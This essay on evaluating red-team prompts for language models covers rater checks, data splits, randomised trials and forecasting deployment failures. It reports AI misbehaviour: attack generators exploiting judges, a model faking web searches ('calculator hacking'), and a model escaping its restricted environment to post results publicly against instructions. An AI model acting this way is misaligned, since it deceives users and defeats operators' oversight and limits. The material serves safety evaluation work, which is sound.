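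"Does this look realistic?" is too vague a question for raters. It is better to ask whether someone who wanted the harmful result would plausibly send the prompt through this product. Most real users never attack a model, so a realistic attack need not resemble an ordinary request. An optimised suffix, for example, looks like nonsense to a person, but a real attacker could paste one into a chat. For an AI agent, raters should also check the environment, since an inbox with three emails and a company called "Example Ltd" could reveal the test even if the attack is well written.

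A team can test realism more directly by mixing test prompts with an equal number of genuine ones and asking raters to tell them apart. If the raters are right about half the time, they can't tell the difference. But the target model may notice patterns that people miss, so the team should also give it the same task, in separate conversations. Its answers are only a rough guide, because a model may describe its suspicions inaccurately or not reveal them.

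The most useful check is to change only the details that suggest a test, such as placeholder names, while keeping the request and the technique the same. If the failure rate rises from 4% to 9%, for example, the original version understated how often the model fails. Each version needs many attempts, so the check suits a sample of the pool better than every prompt.

### Agreement and prediction

A model's ratings may agree closely with people's even if neither set of ratings shows which prompts are worth keeping. Agreement matters if the model is meant to replace human raters, and it is easier to measure than whether the ratings predict yield or training gain.

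The two are connected, because inconsistent ratings can't predict anything well. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between the prompts. The correlation between the ratings and any later outcome can't be higher than the square root of the reliability. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, its correlation with yield can be at most about 0.63. Averaging four independent raters raises the reliability to

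4 × 0.4 / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.73

and the limit to 0.85. More raters can only raise this limit. If all of them prefer vivid prompts, and vivid prompts expose no more failures than dull ones, the reliability may approach 1 while the correlation with yield stays at zero.

No published experiment appears to have compared ratings of red-team prompts with their yield or with the gain from training. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary training data. In Rosser and Lee's experiment on risky financial advice, having a language model read the examples was the best way to choose which ones to delete. A classifier that rates texts by educational value also did well in Jiao and colleagues' pre-training experiments.

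Both results show that ratings of a text can predict what a model learns from it. But in these cases the important trait, such as the recklessness of financial advice, was visible in the text. A red-team prompt's training value depends on what the target model already resists and which other prompts are in the set. A rater who sees only the prompt's text knows neither, and might have dismissed the role-play prompts that proved so useful for defence in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

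### Checking raters with planted items

A team can test its raters before it knows any outcomes by planting items whose correct relative ratings it already knows. Delcourt and colleagues did this with software diagrams by introducing a defect, such as a missing element, and counting how often a model reported it. Across six combinations of model and instructions, the test largely identified the same better performers as the human review, and it needed no human labels once the defects were in place.

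For red-team prompts, the procedure could be:

1. Insert 20 prompts twice, far apart in the list. The difference between the two ratings shows how consistent each rater is.
2. Add 20 paraphrases of attacks from the team's catalogue. A rater who can recognise novelty should give them low scores for it.
3. Weaken 20 strong prompts, for example by removing the detail that makes the request dangerous, and include both versions. The weaker version should get a lower rating for severity.
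4. Keep the raters unaware of which items are planted, and change the order for each rater.

A rater who guesses will put the stronger version first in about half the pairs. Such a rater will get at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. The test is too small to rank good raters, though, because a rater who gets 18 right could have a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%.

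The team should run both versions of each weakened prompt to confirm that the weakened one is worse, because deleting a clumsy sentence may improve a prompt. Delcourt and colleagues warn of a similar problem with diagrams, where removing a superfluous element repairs the diagram instead of damaging it.

Planted defects can also be too easy to spot. Deleting half a prompt tests little more than whether the rater is paying attention. Delcourt and colleagues therefore created some defects with simple rules and had a language model write other, more plausible ones. If raters list faults instead of comparing versions, the team also needs unaltered prompts as controls, because a rater who finds fault with everything will detect every planted defect.

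A model's ratings may be more reliable for some criteria than for others. For example, it might reliably recognise weakened requests but give high novelty scores to paraphrases of old attacks. The team could then keep the model's severity ratings and replace its novelty ratings with a search of the catalogue that shows a person the closest matches for each prompt.

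## Checking that a value score predicts what it should

Planted items show whether raters notice differences that the team already knows about. They don't show whether highly rated prompts go on to expose more failures or improve a model more in training. To find that out, a team has to compare the scores with later results. One procedure fits every kind of score:

1. State the outcome that the score should predict.
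2. Set aside some attack families, models or dates, and develop the score without them.
3. Score the same prompts twice to see how much the scores change by chance.
4. Choose one set of prompts by the score and others by simpler methods, at the same total cost.
5. Measure the outcome with a judge and a grouping rule that played no part in the score.
6. Compare the sets, and repeat the check when the target model changes.

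The outcome in step 1 is different for each score.

| Score | Outcome it should predict |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Confirmed failures in new attempts |
| Coverage | Distinct confirmed failure modes, in sets of equal size |
| Yield | New failure modes from the seed's next variants |
| Discrimination | The ranking of later models on separate items |
| Training gain, or an estimate of it | Resistance to unfamiliar attacks, and over-refusal, after retraining |
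| Ratings | Whichever of these outcomes the team wants the ratings to stand in for |

For estimates of training gain, the linear datamodeling score already does part of this job.

### Holding out families, models and dates

The simplest check is to split the pool at random, develop the score on one part and test it on the other. Near-duplicates make this check too easy to pass. If the prompts come in groups of three near-duplicates and the team develops the score on a random 80% of the pool, a prompt in the remaining 20% has a 96% chance of having at least one near-duplicate in that 80%. A score that only reproduces past results will then seem to predict new ones.

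*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect hidden instructions in the material a model reads, avoids leakage by keeping every paraphrase and disguised version of a source example in the same part of the data split. *Gate AI* (2026) tests a detector with data split by individual prompt and again with data split by groups of related prompts, then uses the difference in results to measure leakage. A team could test a value score the same way.

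Removing near-duplicates may not be enough, because prompts from one source often share a format or a style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used prompts from 18 datasets to train simple classifiers that tell attacks from harmless prompts based on a language model's internal activity. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

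The classifiers probably relied partly on recognising the dataset. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, and a separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Similarly, if role-play prompts happened to expose many failures in the past, a value score might favour a prompt just because it looks like role-play.

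Holding out an attack family doesn't always lower performance. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. But all four families are attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, so they may have a lot in common. The test also held out only attacks, so the detector may have learned to recognise the harmless prompts rather than the attacks.

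The second hold-out is by model. A team develops the score on older models and tests it on newer ones, because a random split would mix old and new models in both halves and couldn't show whether the score still works on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fall on newer models. A ranking of prompts would still hold if they all lost strength equally, but not if developers fix the weaknesses that some families of prompts exploit and leave others.

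The third is by date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They simulated the dates of many jailbreaks from votes on a website where people shared them, so the speed of the decline is approximate. The decline was gradual enough to correct by retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, which cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

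A team that uses someone else's classifier or rating model has one more source of leakage to check, the model's training data, which the team doesn't control. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares one detector's published training data with the benchmark on which the detector had scored well.

### Comparing at equal cost

A value score should beat three simpler ways of choosing prompts: drawing them at random, taking those with the highest attack success rate, and drawing a sample balanced across attack families. If it beats the random draw but not the balanced one, the team can save money by using the family labels instead.

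A comparison between prompts chosen by a score and prompts chosen at random has to include the cost of calculating the score. Suppose a team has the budget for 3,000 attempts, and calculating the score costs as much as 2,000 of them. Prompts chosen by the score expose two new failures per 100 attempts, and random prompts expose one. With the score, the team can make only 1,000 attempts and finds 20 new failures. Without it, the team makes 3,000 attempts and finds 30. The score would have to triple the rate of discovery to break even in one round, but a smaller increase would be enough if the team could reuse the score in later rounds.

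Comparing a selected set with many random sets is more reliable than comparing it with one, because a single random set may be unusually good or bad. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew 100 random sets of each size when they tested short benchmarks. Each random set had the same number of items from each benchmark as the selected set, and the researchers used the same method to convert results from the random and selected sets to full scores, so the remaining difference came from which items they had chosen.

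Scoring the prompts twice also keeps the team from mistaking lucky prompts for good ones. If 1,000 prompts all have a true success rate of 20% and the team tries each ten times, about 33 will succeed at least five times by luck. These will look like the best prompts, but in ten new attempts they will average two successes, like the rest. The team should choose prompts using one set of attempts and measure their success rates on another. The rank correlation between the two rounds shows how reliable the scores are, much as split halves did for item discrimination.

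### How a check becomes circular

New attempts remove the effect of luck but not of a judge's consistent mistakes. Suppose every prompt in a pool of 1,000 has a true failure rate of 2%, so no prompt is better than another. The judge catches every real failure and raises no false alarms on 900 of the prompts. The other 100 prompts produce oddly styled answers, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of those that are acceptable.

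| | The 100 prompts with the highest measured ASR | 100 random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the same judge in new attempts | 41% | 6% |
| Confirmed by people | 2% | 2% |

If the same judge is used again, the prompts selected by the score seem seven times as effective, but people who check the responses would see no difference. Further attempts with that judge would only reinforce the mistake.

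A second automated judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Chouldechova and colleagues compared two ways of picking the most promising of several responses before the judge graded it. Picking with a separate scoring model gave only a slightly lower ASR than picking with the judge itself. Sharing a judge may have done little harm, or the scoring model may have shared the judge's errors, since both had the same kind of training on the same kind of data. People should grade at least a random sample of the responses.

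The rule for grouping failures can cause the same problem. Suppose a team picks 20 prompts because their embeddings are far apart, and groups the resulting failures by embedding. The failures are likely to fall into many groups even if one repair would fix them all, so the score appears to predict distinct failure modes. In that case, grouping the failures by the repair that removes them would put them all in one group.

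A milder case of the problem is using the same measure of success to select and to grade, as Zhou and colleagues did with greedy selection in their comparison.

### A randomised trial

Past records are a poor test of a score if testers have seen it. They will spend more time on prompts with high scores, and those prompts will then expose more failures even if the scores are meaningless. A randomised trial removes this effect:

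1. Before starting, write down the outcome, the number of attempts, the grouping rule and the analysis.
2. Draw one batch of prompts by the score and another at random from the same pool. A third batch could be balanced across families.
3. Assign testing sessions to the batches at random, with the same budget for each session. Don't tell the testers which batch they have.
4. Mix all the responses together, remove anything that identifies the batch, and have people grade and group them.
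5. Count the failure modes that were not in the catalogue before the trial.

Blind grading matters because a grader who believes in the score may decide borderline cases in its favour.

If the outcome is the share of attempts that succeed, a standard formula gives the number of attempts needed in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms. The number 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 6% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 745 attempts in each arm. For 4% and 3%, it gives about 5,300.

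These figures assume independent attempts. If the team tries each prompt ten times and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many attempts, or about 1,420 in each arm, from 142 prompts.

### Counting distinct failure modes

The formula doesn't work for the number of distinct failure modes. A success counts whatever happened in the other attempts, but a failure mode counts only the first time it appears. If each attempt has a chance qᵢ of exposing mode i, the expected number of modes after n attempts is

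Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose there are ten equally common modes to find. Random prompts cause a failure in 3% of attempts and score-chosen prompts in 6%.

| Attempts in each arm | Modes found with random prompts | Modes found with score-chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 745 | 8.9 | 9.9 |

With 745 attempts in each arm, the trial is large enough to detect the doubled success rate, but by then both arms have found nearly all the modes. A team that compared only the final number of modes would probably conclude that the score makes no difference, so it should also count modes at several earlier points.

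To judge whether a difference could be due to luck, the team can treat each session, rather than each attempt, as one observation. The next table shows an invented trial with four sessions in each arm. The numbers in the session columns identify the new failure modes found.

| Arm | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Average per session | Distinct modes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
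| Score-chosen | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Random | 1 | 5 | 2, 6 | 7 | 1.25 | 5 |

A *permutation test* measures how often a difference this large would appear if the labels made no difference. There are 70 ways to assign eight sessions to two arms of four. In six of them, or about 9%, the averages differ by at least as much as they did in the trial, so the evidence for the score is weak. With three sessions in each arm, there are only 20 ways, and even the most extreme result would have a probability of 10%. A trial therefore needs at least four sessions in each arm, and preferably more.

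The score-chosen sessions found twice as many modes per session on average but fewer distinct modes in total, because they kept finding the same ones. A team with time for one session would prefer the score, while a team planning a long campaign might do better with random prompts. The permutation test can use either the average or the total, but the team should decide which one matters before it sees the results.

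### When the score becomes a target

A score that worked in a trial may stop working once people or programs try to maximise it, which is often called Goodhart's law. Testers who are paid for each flagged failure have a reason to submit many versions of one attack. Reinforcement learning gives an attack generator the same incentive. Attacks that the judge wrongly flags as successful earn the same reward as attacks that cause real failures, so training makes both more common. If wrongly flagged attacks are easier to produce, the generator will mostly learn to produce those.

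In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They trained a model to attack *guardrails*, the filters that screen another model's inputs and outputs. A language model, Opus 4.8, judged whether each attack had broken the intended rule. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge had marked as successful but whose accompanying explanation suggested that something else had gone wrong. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 by hand and found that none had achieved its goal.

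The figure shows that a reward can go to attacks that failed at their assigned task. It does not mean that most of the judge's verdicts were wrong, because the researchers had looked for suspicious cases. It also does not prove that the attacker had learned to exploit the judge, because the judge could have made the same mistakes on attacks from any source.

They also tested other models as judges. A small model trained on Opus's verdicts agreed with Opus on 92% of test cases, while a model called Jev agreed on only 80%. But Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. This is partly because Jev is stricter overall, as it rejected about a third of all the attacks that Opus had counted as successful. The researchers did not test the small model on the false successes, so it may agree with Opus partly because it repeats Opus's mistakes.

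Some false successes come from the attack rather than the response. In one task, the attacker had to slip a given name or phone number past a detector of personal data. An attack that leaves out this detail can pass the detector, but it hasn't done the task. An earlier automated check accepted 13.5% of the attacks that lacked the required detail.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used a test closer to the procedure above. They trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker model on one set of attack goals, with a language model as the judge. They then tested it on goals it had not seen in training and measured success with *detectors*, programs that mostly search a response for set patterns.

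| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals, language model as judge | 34% | 85% | 51 points |
| New goals, detectors | 21% | 29% | 8 points |

The gain on the second test is about a sixth of the gain on the first. Both the goals and the way of measuring success changed between the tests, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from each. Testing the new goals with both the judge and the detectors would separate the two effects. The detectors can also miss an unusual success or mistake an unusual refusal for a success.

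Padmakumar and colleagues found few signs that the attacker exploited its judge, which they attribute to the variety of goals and grading instructions. In their earlier experiments, an attacker rewarded for a single goal with a single detector exploited the detector more often. Some training beyond the first pass through the data raised success on the training goals but lowered it on some new ones.

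A team that trains an attack generator can watch for this by keeping one judge out of the training and having people check a random sample of successes after every round. If the reward keeps rising but the success rate that people confirm doesn't, the team should stop training and repair the judge that produces the reward.

### How prompts lose value

Even a prompt that nobody has gamed loses testing value when a developer trains on it. The model may have learned the general lesson or only the wording, and testing it on the same prompt can't show which. After the Rainbow Teaming training, for example, held-out prompts from the same searches almost never worked, but a new search still found many that did.

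Publishing a prompt has a similar effect, because other developers may train on it without saying so. A team can estimate this effect by writing new prompts that apply the same techniques to similar requests. If people judge the two sets equally difficult but a model fails on 2% of the published prompts and 9% of the new ones, the published set probably makes the model look safer than it is.

These losses are a reason to divide a pool before anyone uses it:

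1. Group every prompt with its variants, its near-duplicates and the seed it came from.
2. Assign whole attack families at random to training, routine testing or a sealed final test. With 20 families, for example, 12 could go to training and four to each kind of test.
3. Within the training families, hold back some groups of prompts. The results on these show how well the model handles familiar techniques, and the results on the test families show how well it handles new ones.
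4. Keep the sealed test away from the people who train the model, and record every use. If a team picks the best of many versions by their results on the sealed test, it has started to train on that test indirectly.
5. If anyone trains on a test prompt, move its whole group to the training side and replace it.

A team should split its prompts into training and test sets before scoring them. If it trains on the highest-scoring prompts and tests on the rest, its results will look better than they should.

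A prompt that no longer causes a failure can still serve as a *regression test*, which checks whether an old fault has come back. The team should keep a few differently worded prompts for each repaired failure mode and run them on every new version. If the fault returned and caused failures in 5% of attempts, 59 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

Regression results should be reported separately from results on new prompts. If a model passes 500 old prompts and fails on 20 of 100 new ones, the combined failure rate of 3.3% would hide the 20% failure rate on new attacks.

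After a model update, the team can start by re-scoring perhaps 100 prompts, drawn evenly from high, middle and low scores, rather than the whole pool. If the new ranking is close to the old one, the old scores are still usable. Otherwise, the team should re-score every prompt it plans to use.

The sample should include prompts that never worked, because a prompt's value can also rise. *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes resist a complicated attack only because they can't follow its instructions. A more capable successor might follow them, so a prompt like C1 could start to work after an update that otherwise improves the model.

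### Comparing test results with real use

The hardest outcome to predict is how often a model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They compared two kinds of test. The first used "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The second, *deployment simulation*, used ordinary conversations:

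1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use automated graders to count each kind of misbehaviour.
4. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers first checked whether each test could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Both tests covered nine kinds of prohibited content across three changes of model. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%), which is close to chance.

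Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures on any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three, the challenging prompts were right in seven out of ten cases, and the random sample of ordinary conversations was right in nine out of ten. The prompts that broke earlier models therefore had some predictive value, but they predicted behavior in ordinary use less well than the random sample did.

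The simulation also predicted the rates themselves, and most of its predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers had publicly registered their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and a rule for scoring them:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the predicted rate, and K is the number of failures in N real responses. A lower loss is better, and the true rate gives the lowest loss on average.

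The simulation had a lower average loss than predictions based on the challenging prompts, but the strength of this evidence is uncertain. A difference that large would occur by chance 13% of the time with the predictions filed before release, 0.6% with a version revised after release but before anyone saw the results, and 5% after the researchers corrected errors they found later. They say the 5% figure should not count as confirmation.

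The simulation also failed to beat the simplest prediction, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher. Many rates had hardly changed, which made "no change" hard to beat. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer for 8. Tests of safety forecasts should include a comparison with a no-change prediction.

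The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. With a perfect copy of that software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

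Because the same graders measured both the predictions and the results, the study shows only that the simulation predicts what those graders report. If they miss a kind of deception, they will miss it both before and after release, and the two rates will still match. Having people grade a sample from each stage would test whether this happens.

The study also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be and still be detected. In about 700,000 real conversations, a type that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. The researchers allowed for up to ten such types, which keeps the chance of missing any of them below 5%. They found none for GPT-5.4. But the calculation assumes that their automated search detects everything that appears at least ten times, and the only evidence for this is that it would have found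 calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Outside researchers can't sample private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Its predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private data.

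Some failures appear only in kinds of use that earlier conversations don't contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it did things the existing tests had not caught. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post its results on a public website, although it was told to post them only on Slack. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents and changed the model and its safeguards.

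OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these new tests also made it behave more safely in real use. A value score needs this kind of link, but the company gives no figures for it and added new monitoring at the same time. To measure the link, a developer could build tests from a randomly chosen half of the incidents and check whether improvement on those tests also reduces the kinds of failure seen in the other half.
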